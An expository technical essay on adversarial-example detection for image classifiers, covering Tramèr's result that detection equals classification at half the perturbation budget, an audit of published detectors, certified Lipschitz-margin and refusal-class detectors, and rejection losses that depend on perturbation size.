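### Detecting errors and correcting them

The factor of two also appears in error-correcting codes, which protect messages against noise. Suppose a sender repeats every bit three times, so that the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits of 000, the result is invalid, so the receiver can detect the error. The receiver can also correct a single flip, say to 001, by choosing the nearest valid message. But after two flips, say to 011, the nearest valid message is 111, which is wrong. So the code can detect two errors but correct only one.

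Tramèr compares clean inputs to valid messages, and searching for a nearby input that the detector accepts to choosing the nearest valid message. The comparison shows why a defender can't have both the full range of detection and a label for every input. If the valid messages are 000 and 111, a receiver who sees 011 doesn't know whether noise flipped one bit of 111 or two bits of 000, and must either reject the message or risk correcting it to the wrong one. Likewise, a defender who receives a suspicious image can't tell how far the attacker moved it. Rejecting the image is safe for perturbations up to ε, but the label from the search is reliable only up to ε/2.

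The two results together fix how much detection can help at each budget. Let C(ε) be the highest robust accuracy that any classifier could reach at ε, however slow, and let D(ε) be the highest robust accuracy with detection. The theorem gives D(ε) ≤ C(ε/2), and the converse gives D(ε) ≥ C(ε/2), so for L2 and L∞

D(ε) = C(ε/2).

Detection therefore doubles the budget at which a given robust accuracy is possible.

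### An audit of 14 detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check published detection results. If a paper's results imply a classifier far better than any known, either they amount to an unreported breakthrough in classification, or they would not hold against a stronger attack.

Few of the papers reported robust accuracy with detection, so he often had to work out a lower bound from other figures:

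robust accuracy with detection ≥ 1 − (false-positive rate + share of attacks missed + error rate on clean inputs).

For example, Raghuram and colleagues' CIFAR-10 detector missed at most 19% of attacks at a false-positive rate of at most 20%, and its classifier mislabelled 5% of clean images. The bound is 100% − 19% − 20% − 5% = 56%. This can be an underestimate, because an image that is both mislabelled and wrongly refused counts twice. Tramèr chose detectors whose papers gave enough detail for this calculation, which excluded those that reported only an AUROC.

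| Detector | Data | Budget ε | Robust accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grosse | MNIST | L∞ 0.5 | at least 98% | 94% |
| Ma, Li | MNIST | L2 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Raghuram | MNIST | L2 8.9 | at least 74% | 0% |
| Yin | CIFAR-10 | L2 1.7 | at least 90% | 66% |
| Feinman | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2 2.9 | at least 75% | 30% |
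| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2 4.0 | at least 56% | 10% |
| Ma and Liu | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 4/255 | at least 96% | 85% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 8/255 | at least 66% | 79% |
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |
| Li, Bradshaw | CIFAR-10 | L∞ 26/255 | at least 80% | 44% |
| Xu (feature squeezing) | ImageNet | L2 1.0 | at least 67% | 54% |
| Ma and Liu | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | at least 68% | 55% |
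| Jha | ImageNet | L∞ 2/255 | at least 30% | 55% |
| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | L∞ 10/255 | at least 76% | 30% |
| Yu | ImageNet | L∞ 26/255 | at least 7% | 5% |

For all but two of the 14 detectors, Roth's and Jha's, the published results implied a classifier better than the best known. Tramèr describes the implied classifiers as far beyond the state of the art. That is fair for most of them, but the gap is only two percentage points for Yu's detector, four for Grosse's and seven for Feinman's.

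Miller and colleagues' result is a clearer case. They reported 75% for their detector at an L2 budget of 2.9, which implies that a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45 exists. The best classifier reached 30% at that distance.

Raghuram and colleagues' MNIST result raises a different problem, because its budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8. If the detector accepts the 8 and labels it "8", it has failed on the 3, for which the correct label is still "3". If it refuses the 8, it has failed on a clean image. The detector can therefore succeed on at most one of the two images. Raghuram and colleagues used adaptive attacks, so their high figure suggests that the attacks were too weak.

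### Comparing the claims with newer classifiers

Classifiers have improved since the audit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) publicly ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced. The table compares the models used in the audit, or close relatives, with the best in the ranking.

| Data and budget | Audit's source of classifiers | Robust accuracy | Best in the ranking |
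|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), no outside data | 64.58% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), no outside data | 80.42% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | Engstrom and colleagues (2019) | 29.22% | 59.68% |

The ImageNet comparison was already out of date in 2022, since the ranking includes a 2020 model with 38.14%. Some of the newer CIFAR-10 models also had extra training data, so not all of the improvement comes from better methods.

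Progress in the ranking has since stalled. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) notes that the ranking's newest model dates from 2024. He lists one CIFAR-10 model at 75.28%, rather than the 73.10% that Croce and colleagues give, because he uses only its score under AutoAttack.

Five detectors' results still imply classifiers better than any in the ranking. A model's robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so its accuracy at a large budget can't be higher than at a small one. On CIFAR-10, the best model reaches 73.71% at 8/255, while Lee's result implies 81% at 10/255 and Li's implies 80% at 13/255. Yin's result implies 90% at an L2 distance of 0.85, above the best figure of 84.97% at 0.5. On ImageNet, Hendrycks and Gimpel's result implies 76% at 5/255, compared with 59.68% at 4/255. Ma and Liu's CIFAR-10 result implies 96% at 2/255, above the highest accuracy on clean images of any robust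 model in the L∞ ranking, 95.23%.

Ma and Liu's ImageNet result no longer looks so surprising. It implies a classifier with 68% accuracy at 1/255. The best ImageNet model in the ranking has an accuracy of 78.62% on clean images and 59.68% at 4/255, and a straight line between these points gives about 74% at 1/255. The ranking has no results at an L2 distance of 1.45, so we can't directly reassess Miller's detector.

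The same check applies to a newer detector, which Gao and colleagues based on a network's training history. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet18 network, it missed 3.56% of PGD attacks at 16/255, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Bunzel reports a clean accuracy of 93.02% for an ordinarily trained network of this kind, an error rate of about 7%. If the detector did as well against every attack, its robust accuracy with detection would be at least 88% at 16/255. That would imply a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 8/255, over 14 points better than the best in the ranking. Gao and colleagues tested only a few attacks and do not claim that level of robustness, but the calculation shows how far their detection rate is from a worst-case result.

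Even if someone could carry out the search, a detector built by the converse from a current classifier would refuse many clean images. The best CIFAR-10 model would give a detector with a robust accuracy of 73.71% at 16/255, but accuracy on clean images would fall from the model's 93.68% to 73.71%. The detector would therefore refuse at least about one clean image in five, which is about four times the 5% false-positive rate common in tests of detectors.

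### Fixed attacks and slow classifiers

A high detection rate against a fixed list of attacks does not conflict with the theorem, which covers every perturbation within the budget. Tramèr treated such rates as estimates of the worst case, and he considers the lack of adaptive testing the main reason they were so high. The audit therefore shows that the rates could hold against all attackers only with a breakthrough in classification, but it doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong.

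Earlier attacks are direct evidence against extending several of the detectors. Carlini and Wagner had evaded Grosse's and Feinman's, and Sharma and Chen had bypassed feature squeezing on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner concluded from their attacks that researchers knew of no intrinsic property that separates adversarial examples from ordinary images.

Computing time leaves a larger gap in the argument. The theorem's classifier relies on a search too slow to run in practice, but the audit compares it with fast classifiers. Croce and colleagues would exclude it from their ranking, which omits models that run an optimisation loop for each input because such defences often hinder gradient-based attacks without being much more robust. If slow inference does add robustness, a detector could be as good as its inventors reported without implying that a better fast classifier exists.

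Tramèr acknowledges that nobody has ruled this out, but he argues that data is the scarcer resource. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, in an artificial task with Gaussian data, a more robust classifier needs more training examples, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, training on attacked images can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training set, so the difficulty seems to be generalising to new images. The theorem's classifier gets no additional data and can use its unlimited computing time only after training.

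Later theoretical work makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that a slow search would make a classifier more robust. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) prove that a defence that does more computation after seeing the input can be strictly stronger than every defence that publishes a fixed model. The proof relies on several cryptographic assumptions, and they present it in connection with generative tasks, so it doesn't show that a slow search would help an image classifier. In an earlier version, *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) find that detecting attacks and neutralising them are equivalent for classification but not for generative tasks. The agreement between Tramèr's theorem and certified detectors, whose results are proven, is better evidence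 that the factor of two holds in practice.

A limit that applies to every classifier, however slow, also applies to detectors at twice the distance. Tsipras and colleagues proved that in some tasks no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy at ε. By the theorem, no detector in those tasks can have both at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper gives this distance as ε/2, which appears to be a slip, since the theorem halves the distance in going from a detector to a classifier.) Results showing only that a robust classifier is hard to compute don't carry over, because a fast detector would imply only a slow classifier, which those results don't rule out.

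### Attacks without a distance

The theorem does not apply to an image synthesised from scratch, because there is no original from which to measure ε or ε/2. The proof would still work if the distance between two images were defined as 0 when they have the same true label and 1 when they do not, since this distance satisfies the triangle inequality and an attacker with a budget below 1 could submit any image that keeps the label. But the classifier would then have to search through images with the same true label as the submitted one, so it would need to know that label already.

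Removing the limit while keeping the L2 norm doesn't help either. Every image would then be within the budget, including clean images of other classes, so the problem with the MNIST budget of 8.9 would affect every pair of images with different labels. A detector could succeed on images of at most one class.

The theorem covers only some of the perturbations made by a generator with a soft size bound. If an AdvGAN perturbation has an L2 size below ε, either a detector that is robust at ε will catch it or the classifier will still give the correct label. This guarantee does not cover perturbations from the same generator that exceed ε.

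## Certified detection within a declared radius

The detector in Tramèr's converse has to examine every image near the one it receives, which takes far too long. A defender can skip that search if they know a limit on how fast the classifier's scores can change, because an attacker with a limited budget can then push an image only a limited distance past the decision boundary. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* describes a detector based on this principle. The defender declares an L2 radius ε, and the detector refuses every input whose margin is too small for that radius.

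### How far an attack can get

A classifier gives each label a score. The classifier is L-Lipschitz if moving the input by a distance t changes the list of scores by at most L · t. The margin q(x) is the highest score minus the second-highest.

Suppose the classifier gives an original x the label y, and gives the attacked version x′ another label, j. On x, label y leads j by at least q(x). On x′, label j leads y by at least q(x′). The difference between the two scores has therefore changed by at least q(x) + q(x′). If one score rises by a and the other falls by b, the pair moves a distance of √(a² + b²), which is never less than (a + b)/√2. Since the scores can move by at most L‖δ‖₂,

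q(x) + q(x′) ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

For L∞ perturbations the constant is 2 instead of √2.

The defender sees only x′ and doesn't know q(x), but q(x) can't be negative. Every successful attack within ε therefore has a margin of at most √2 · L · ε, so a detector that refuses every input with a margin up to that value catches all of these attacks, whatever method produced them.

In the straight-boundary example, let ‖w‖₂ = 10, so that one label's lead over the other changes by at most 10 per unit of distance, and √2 · L = 10. For a declared radius of 1.2, the detector refuses every input with a margin of up to 12, which is every input within 1.2 of the boundary. The clean input at a distance of 1.0 has a margin of 10, so the detector refuses it.

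The converse detector accepted that input and still caught every attack on it, while refusing only inputs within 0.6 of the boundary. The Lipschitz-margin detector has a different aim, which is to catch successful attacks on any input, even one that was almost on the boundary before the attack. The table compares the two detectors for attacks of size 1.2.

| Clean input's distance from the boundary | Deepest attack | Refusing within 0.6 | Refusing within 1.2 |
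|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 past it | Refuses the clean input, misses the attack | Refuses both |
| 1.0 | 0.2 past it | Accepts the clean input, catches the attack | Refuses both |
| 1.3 | Cannot cross | Accepts the clean input | Accepts the clean input |

The wider band accepts only those clean inputs that no attack within ε could push across the boundary. The classifier would have labelled these correctly under attack without any detector, so the band does not improve robust accuracy with detection. It turns the attacker's successes on fragile inputs into refusals, but it also refuses those inputs when nobody has attacked them. This may be worthwhile if the attacker can choose which photograph to start from, since a sensible attacker would choose a borderline one. The paper argues that in security work a missed attack is worse than a refused clean input, and it assumes that refused inputs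 go to a human reviewer, a second identity check or, in a car, a safe stop.

A defender who prefers the other aim can use the same inequality with half the threshold. If the detector accepts both x and x′, each has a margin above √2 · L · ε/2, so their sum exceeds √2 · L · ε and the perturbation is larger than ε. This gives the converse of the halving theorem without the slow search, for classifiers whose L is known. The paper does not evaluate this version.

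### When the limit is known

A useful value of L is available only for networks designed to have one. The paper uses SortNet, whose design guarantees L = 1, on CIFAR-10. The detector provably refuses every successful attack within the declared radius, and the share of clean images that it also refuses rises from 10.5% at ε = 0.1 to 31.5% at 0.3, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95.0% at 1.0. (The paper's discussion gives 35–41% at 0.5, but in its own table those figures belong to versions that estimate L.)

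With the halved threshold, protecting every accepted image against attacks of size up to 1.0 would require refusing 58.5% of clean images, while the full threshold requires refusing 95%.

Refusing inputs that cannot be certified is an older idea. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, described a method guaranteed to detect every adversarial example within a norm bound, though it also flags some clean inputs. The new paper compares its rule with detectors of this type, which refuse an input if its certified radius is below ε. At ε = 0.3, the SortNet-based detector refuses 59.0% of clean images, nearly twice as many as the new rule.

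This advantage is hard to account for. The standard certified radius is q(x)/(√2 · L), so requiring a radius of at least ε is the same as requiring a margin q(x) of at least √2 · L · ε. With the same network, norm and constant, the two rules would refuse the same images. The difference presumably comes from how the radius was calculated in each case, which the paper doesn't explain.

### When the limit has to be estimated

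For an ordinary network, computed bounds on L are so large that the detector would refuse everything. The paper replaces L with a local estimate, L′. When an image z arrives, the defender runs a ten-step attack on it, staying within ε, and stops if the label changes. Call the result z′, and let q′ be the lead that z's label still has there, which is negative if another label has overtaken it. The estimate is

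L′ = (q(z) − q′) / (√2 · ε),

and the basic detector refuses z if q(z) + q′ ≤ √2 · L′ · ε.

Putting the estimate into the test gives q(z) + q′ ≤ q(z) − q′, which simplifies to q′ ≤ 0. So the basic detector refuses an image exactly when the ten-step search changes its label. This is the construction from Tramèr's converse, with a fast search instead of an exhaustive one and a radius of ε instead of ε/2. It catches attacks because the clean original, which has a different label, is always within ε of the attacked image.

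A refined version also moves the image towards a nearby point where the classifier is more confident, and includes that point in the estimate. Given the same z′, it refuses every image that the basic version refuses, and sometimes refuses others as well.

The simplified test also explains the false positives. A clean image sets off the detector if a small perturbation could change its label, so the false-positive rate should be close to the success rate of attacks on the undefended classifier. This agrees with measurements on ImageNet at ε = 0.5, where the basic detector rejects 34.4% of clean images and two attacks of that size fool the classifier on 23.8% and 46.6%.

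On a standard CIFAR-10 network, VGG16, both versions refused every image that the basic iterative method had altered successfully. The paper describes 62–82% of these attacks as both refused and formally certified. The condition is that L′ be at least

L* = (q(x) + q(x′)) / (√2 · ‖δ‖₂),

the rate at which the scores really changed between the original and the attacked image. (The refined version has a similar condition.) If it holds, the proof goes through for that pair.

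This is a much weaker claim than the one for SortNet. Calculating L* requires the clean original, which a defender never has, so only an experimenter can tell which refusals were certified. The percentage also depends on the attack, whereas a guarantee for a radius would cover every attack within it. Against an adaptive attack, the certified share on CIFAR-10 fell to between 3% and 31%, depending on ε. Using the highest of several estimates raised it to between 67.5% and 99.5%. In the paper's tests, this stronger estimate raised the false-positive rate by up to 7.3 percentage points and roughly doubled the running time.

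The adaptive attack, which looks for the misclassified image with the largest margin within ε, rarely evaded the detector. It never succeeded undetected on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it did so at most 2.8% of the time against the basic version and 0.9% against the refined one. But the attack did not directly target the detectors' weak point, the ten-step search, which might fail to find a label that is there. I expect an attack designed to target the search would do better, though nobody has reported one.

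### The price in false positives

The table gives the share of clean images refused at each declared radius. The SortNet row shows the version whose proof covers every attack. The other rows show the refined detector with an estimated L, which caught at least 99% of the attacks in these tests.

| Classifier and data | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 1.0% | 5.5% | 8.5% | 17.5% |
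| SortNet, CIFAR-10 | 10.5% | 31.5% | 58.5% | 95.0% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 29.9% | 75.8% | 93.6% | 99.7% |
| VGG16 after adversarial training, CIFAR-10 | 7.6% | 20.0% | 32.2% | Not reported |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9.4% | 23.7% | 32.8% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 3.6% | 8.2% | 15.4% | 26.6% |

The best ImageNet result is for ViT-B/16, a transformer network, at ε = 0.1. The detector detected 100% of attacks and rejected 3.6% of clean images, while A²D, a recent detector without guarantees, detected 89.5% and rejected 11.2%. At ε = 1.0, the detector still detected more attacks than A²D (99.3% versus 93.1%) but rejected more clean images (26.6% versus 11.2%).

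These radii are small. On a 224 × 224 colour image, an L2 size of 0.1 corresponds to changing about 650 of the 150,528 values by one level out of 255. Changing every value by the customary 8/255 gives an L2 size of about 12.2. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 corresponds to changing every value by about 2.3 levels, and at that radius the detector on an ordinary VGG16 is close to useless because it refuses 93.6% of clean images. An L∞ version in the same paper, tested on the same network, refused 90.5% of clean images at 2/255, a quarter of the customary limit.

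Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked images, reduced the same detector's false positive rate from 93.6% to 32.2%. Training had moved the boundary away from most clean images, so fewer of them had another label within 0.5. A more robust classifier therefore makes a better detector, as the converse of the halving theorem would suggest, and using a detector does not avoid the difficulty of building a robust classifier. Even with adversarial training, a service that could tolerate only 5% false positives would have to declare a radius of about 0.05, where the rate was 4.0%.

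Running time is another drawback. The paper suggests that a self-driving car has tens of milliseconds to process an image. On the graphics processor used in the tests, the basic detector took 190 milliseconds per ImageNet picture and the refined one took 421. Both are still far faster than a detector based on randomised smoothing, which took 3.8 seconds, but they would suit content moderation better than driving.

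Shumailov and colleagues had earlier proposed the opposite guarantee, under which clean inputs pass but some attacks may get through. In the paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, the earlier detector caught at most 24.3% of PGD attacks with an L2 size of 0.01. The refined Lipschitz-margin detector caught all of them and rejected 3% of clean images.

For the adaptive attack on ImageNet, the basic detector's true-positive rate rose from 87.4% at ε = 0.1 to 98.8% at ε = 1.0. The defender declares a new radius each time, and the detector for 1.0 catches more attacks because it rejects more images overall, including 54.8% of clean images, compared with 9.0% for 0.1. The higher true-positive rate therefore doesn't show that larger perturbations are easier to detect.

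If the declared radius stays fixed and the attacker exceeds it, the guarantee no longer holds. The paper makes "no claim about robustness to attackers operating outside the announced" budget, and its ethics statement says that larger perturbations can get past the detector. In the straight-boundary example, a detector that refuses every input within 1.2 of the boundary will miss a perturbation of 2.3, because it moves the clean input to 1.3 past the boundary. The detector will also accept an AdvGAN perturbation with only a soft bound, or an image synthesised from scratch, if the margin is large enough.

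Turning one pixel from black to white has an L2 size of 1.73, more than any radius the paper tested on ImageNet, and a sticker covers many pixels. I therefore doubt that the paper's method suits one of its motivating cases, a sticker on a stop sign, although the paper argues that L2 formulations cover many such physical attacks. Certified patch detection, which limits area instead, fits that threat better.

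### Training a class for refusals

The Lipschitz-margin detector adds a test to an already trained classifier. Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021) instead trained the classifier and detector together in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*. Their network has one extra output, a refusal class, and the system refuses an input when that class scores highest.

Sheikholeslami and colleagues observe that adaptive attacks had broken most detectors, and they conclude that a detector's performance has to be verifiable. Their method resembles the extra "adversarial" class that Grosse and colleagues tried, which an adaptive attacker evaded every time, but it also proves, for a given image, that no perturbation within the L∞ budget can produce a wrong label.

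Write s_y for the score of the true label, s_a for the refusal class and s_k for some wrong label k. As Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes*, set out the condition, the image is safe from label k if

max(s_y − s_k, s_a − s_k) ≥ 0

at every point within the budget. In other words, k never beats both the true label and refusal. The image has a certificate if this holds for every wrong label. The true label may win in one part of the permitted region and refusal in another, which is what gives the system more room than a classifier that must always answer.

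Nobody can check every point separately, so interval bound propagation works with ranges. If ε is 0.1 and a pixel has the value 0.5, the pixel can lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The method carries such ranges through the network one layer at a time until it has a range for every score. For example, if u is between 0.4 and 0.6 and v is between 0.1 and 0.3, the output of a unit that computes 2u − v must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The whole calculation takes only about as much computation as two passes through the network.

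The ranges include every possible value, but they are too wide because they ignore how values depend on each other. If two units both copy u, their difference is always zero, but the calculation allows anything from −0.2 to 0.2. The excess builds up with each layer, so some safe images get no certificate.

The network has to be trained so that these bounds are tight enough to be useful. The loss is a weighted sum of three errors: the ordinary error on clean images, the worst-case error within the budget if only the true label counts as correct, and the worst-case error within the budget if refusal also counts as correct. The weights set the balance between accuracy on clean images and certified accuracy.

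Tramèr compared the results on CIFAR-10 with those of a certified classifier by a different team, at half the budget.

| Detector's L∞ budget | Detector, certified | Classifier at half the budget, certified |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

By the converse of the halving theorem, a classifier with 39% certified accuracy at 4/255 implies a slow detector with the same accuracy at 8/255. Sheikholeslami and colleagues' detector comes within two points of that and is fast enough to use. At 8/255, the classifier had a certified accuracy of 33% and the detector 37%, so being allowed to refuse inputs added a modest four points.

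The agreement is striking, but it rests on two pairs of numbers. Tramèr considers the theorem less informative for certified systems, because slow computation can help there. Given enough time, one could certify any robust classifier by checking every image within the budget. The certified figures are also far below what the best classifiers seem to achieve. At 4/255, the best one in his audit withstood attacks on about 79% of images, while the certified classifier was provably robust on 39%. So the match shows that two kinds of certified training had reached about the same level by 2021, but it doesn't show where the limit lies.

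Baharlouei and colleagues later improved the method by giving the network several refusal classes, reasoning that one class may not cover every kind of adversarial image. Adding classes alone did not help, because the network assigned all the adversarial images to a few of them. A penalty for uneven use of the classes fixed this, and certified accuracy rose by more than five percentage points on CIFAR-10 and two on MNIST compared with a single refusal class.

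Part of the gain from extra refusal classes comes from making safe behaviour easier to prove. In principle, one more layer could merge them into a single class with the same effect, but that layer would also widen the ranges that interval bounds compute. In a small demonstration with 400 points, interval bounds failed to verify 13 points with two refusal classes, and 21 with the equivalent deeper network and one class.

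### A proof about typical geometry

*Provable Adversarial Detection* (Kaul, Babar and colleagues, 2026) is a second recent paper that claims provable detection, but it uses "provable" in a different sense. It compares an image's neighbours in two spaces. The first is the classifier's embedding space, where each image is represented by the internal values the classifier computes just before choosing a label, and images of the same class lie close together. The second contains the images themselves after an unusual kind of rounding.

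The rounding multiplies each pixel value by a power of ten, drops the fraction, and moves the result to a neighbouring prime number. A secret bit for each pixel determines whether it moves down or up. With a factor of 100, a value of 0.38 becomes 38, which lies between the primes 37 and 41, so the result is 0.37 or 0.41. Changing the value from 0.38 to 0.385 doesn't affect the result, because 0.385 also becomes 38.

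An attack moves an image towards the wrong class in the embedding but moves it only slightly among the rounded images, so its neighbours in the two spaces no longer match. The detector measures this mismatch with a Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which compares the shapes of two groups of points using the distances within each group. It calculates three measures of mismatch for the nearest neighbours and three for a fixed set of cluster centres, and a standard classifier uses these six numbers to decide whether the image was attacked.

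The simplest of several results that Kaul and colleagues prove about certified detection is that a pixel's rounded value stays the same if the perturbation is no larger than the distance to the nearest prime. This is slightly wrong as stated. Changing a pixel from 0.38 to 0.379 is a perturbation smaller than 0.01, the distance to the nearest prime, but dropping the fraction from 37.9 gives 37, which is itself prime. If the pixel's secret bit means "up", its rounded value therefore changes from 0.41 to 0.37.

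The slip matters little, because almost nothing is absorbed at the finer setting they discuss, a factor of 10,000. They put the largest absorbable change there at 0.0018, which is less than half of one level out of 255 and smaller than any change to an ordinary image file. By the same figures, rounding moves a value by less than one level, whichever direction the secret bit selects. The rounded images are therefore nearly the same as the originals, and the detector in effect compares an image's neighbours in raw pixels with its neighbours in the embedding. That could still be a good signal, but it is unclear what the primes and the secret add to it.

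The main theorem says that, with high probability, the squared mismatch for an attacked image differs from that for the clean image by at least an amount τ, which grows as

d · σ² · ε²,

minus a term for the natural spread of clean neighbourhoods. Here d is the number of values in the image, ε is the L∞ size of the perturbation and σ describes how sensitive the embedding is to the input. This is a rare theoretical statement that larger perturbations are easier to detect.

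The subtracted term limits the perturbation sizes the theorem covers. If the two terms cancel at 4/255, the theorem guarantees no gap at or below that size, and at 8/255 it guarantees a gap of three times the subtracted term. It also relies on assumptions about the network's sensitivity and the regularity of the neighbourhoods. The lower bound for attacked images requires their neighbours in the embedding to fall into a near group and a far group, with a gap between them wider than the neighbourhood of rounded images. If an attacker finds a perturbation that avoids this pattern, the bound drops to zero. The theorem therefore applies only to perturbations that fit its assumptions, and it does not certify that the detector catches every perturbation of a given size.

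The proofs also cover only the nearest-neighbour part of the detector, and Kaul and colleagues leave the cluster centres to future work. In their tests on four attacks, the nearest-neighbour measures alone correctly classified between 62.5% and 76.2% of images as clean or attacked. With the cluster centres included, the figure was 97% to 98%, so most of the detector's practical performance depends on the part that has no proof.

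Measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 was above 95% for 12 of 13 attacks and 85.7% for Gaussian blur, which distorts both spaces in similar ways. Kaul and colleagues check the predicted gap at four perturbation sizes from 2/255 to 8/255, but their main results give only one accuracy per attack, so they do not show how the detection rate changes with size. These accuracies suggest a weak dependence at most, since accuracy was 97.0% for Carlini and Wagner's minimum-size attack and 98.0% for FGSM, which uses its whole budget.

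Accuracy fell to between 84% and 90% on three datasets when the attackers knew the design but not the secret bits and tried to keep the two spaces consistent.

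## Rejection rules that depend on perturbation size

Robust accuracy with detection counts refusing a clean image as an error but never counts refusing an attacked one as an error, even if the attacker changed a single pixel by one level. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) show that this can hide frequent refusals of barely perturbed images. They tested the detector from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019) on MNIST. It refused only 1.82% of clean digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5% at an L∞ budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, a perturbation of 0.02 or less was enough to trigger a refusal.

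This matters when rejecting an input causes problems. For example, if a self-driving car rejects the image of a faintly marked speed-limit sign, a person has to set the speed.

### Charging for refusals

Chen and colleagues give each refusal a cost between 0 and 1, called the rejection loss, on a scale where a wrong answer costs 1. The cost never rises as the perturbation grows. They reason that a classifier ought to cope with small perturbations, whereas refusing may be the best response to a large one. For a perturbation of size r and a budget ε, they use two kinds of loss:

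- Step loss: 1 if r ≤ α₀ε, and 0 otherwise.
- Ramp loss: (1 − r/ε)ᵗ, which falls smoothly from 1 to 0, and falls faster when t is larger.

The total robust loss is the largest loss an attacker can cause on each image, averaged over all images. An image's loss is 1 if any perturbation within the budget gets a wrong label accepted. Otherwise, it is the rejection loss at the size of the smallest perturbation that the system rejects, or 0 if it rejects none. Only an experimenter who has the original images can calculate this.

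The choice of loss can change which of two systems is better. Suppose that ε = 0.3 and that system A never rejects an input, but an attacker can make it mislabel 6% of images. System B accepts a wrong label on only 4%, but on the other 96% it rejects perturbations larger than 0.2. Under a step loss with α₀ = 0.1, those rejections add no loss, so B is better, with a total of 0.04 against A's 0.06. Under a ramp loss with t = 2, each rejection has a loss of (1 − 0.2/0.3)² ≈ 0.11, which raises B's total to about 0.15 and makes A better. With t = 4, the loss per rejection drops to about 0.012 and B's total to 0.052, so B is better again.

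### Refusing when nearby predictions disagree

Chen and colleagues' own method, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR), searches within a small radius w of the submitted image for one that the classifier labels differently, and refuses the submitted image if it finds one. The basic Lipschitz-margin detector applies the same test with a radius equal to the declared budget. Chen and colleagues instead set w by how many clean images they are willing to refuse. They accepted refusing about 1% of correctly labelled images on MNIST, which gave w = 0.1, and 5% on CIFAR-10, which gave w = 0.0055 (about 1.4/255).

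Their theory shows what a given radius achieves if the search never misses a label change. Suppose the classifier labels an image correctly under every perturbation up to size r, where r is at least w.

- For perturbations up to r − w, the system gives the correct answer, because everything within w of the perturbed image is still within r of the original.
- For perturbations up to r + w, it never accepts a wrong label, by the same argument as in the converse of Tramèr's theorem.

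Setting w = r gives the detector from that converse, which guarantees an answer only on the clean image. With a smaller w, the detector rejects fewer images. In the straight-boundary example, where r is 1.0, setting w to 0.3 gives correct answers for perturbations up to size 0.7 and no accepted errors up to size 1.3. Setting w to 0.6 changes these limits to 0.4 and 1.6.

This largely explains why CPR extended the range well on MNIST and poorly on CIFAR-10. The MNIST network had trained on perturbations up to 0.3, so a radius of 0.1 should protect many digits up to 0.4. At 0.4, the adversarially trained network alone withstood the attacks on no digits, while with CPR its robust accuracy with detection was 90.4%. The CIFAR-10 network had trained at 8/255, and adding a radius of 1.4/255 gives only 9.4/255, far short of the larger test budget of 16/255. At 16/255, CPR raised robust accuracy with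 detection only from 10.8% to 17.1%.

The table compares CPR with a simpler rule that rejects an image when the classifier's highest probability is too low. Both use networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. Each cell gives the total robust loss for the simpler rule, then for CPR.

| Cost of refusing | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step, α₀ = 0.1 | 0.061 → 0.042 | 0.500 → 0.429 | 0.849 → 0.781 |
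| Ramp, t = 4 | 0.065 → 0.058 | 0.501 → 0.430 | 0.849 → 0.782 |
| Ramp, t = 2 | 0.075 → 0.130 | 0.503 → 0.438 | 0.849 → 0.787 |
| Ramp, t = 1 | 0.095 → 0.292 | 0.507 → 0.457 | 0.849 → 0.800 |

On MNIST, the ranking reverses much as it did for systems A and B. CPR accepts fewer errors but rejects many heavily perturbed inputs that the network would have labelled correctly.

On CIFAR-10, CPR does better under every loss. Chen and colleagues report that it reduces the total robust loss by at least 7.3% in relative terms (from 0.849 to 0.787 at 16/255) across the five losses in their main results. For the ramp with t = 1, which appears only in their appendix, the reduction is 5.8%. The remaining loss is very high. Even under the loss that penalizes refusals least, the system fails on about 78% of images at 16/255.

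The attackers in these tests knew about CPR. They looked for perturbations that would produce a wrong label without triggering a refusal, and for slight perturbations that would trigger one. Chen and colleagues counted an image as a failure if any of their attacks succeeded. At 8/255, the best attack designed for CPR lowered the TRADES network's robust accuracy with detection to 57.2%, compared with 61.5% for AutoAttack, which does not account for the refusal rule.

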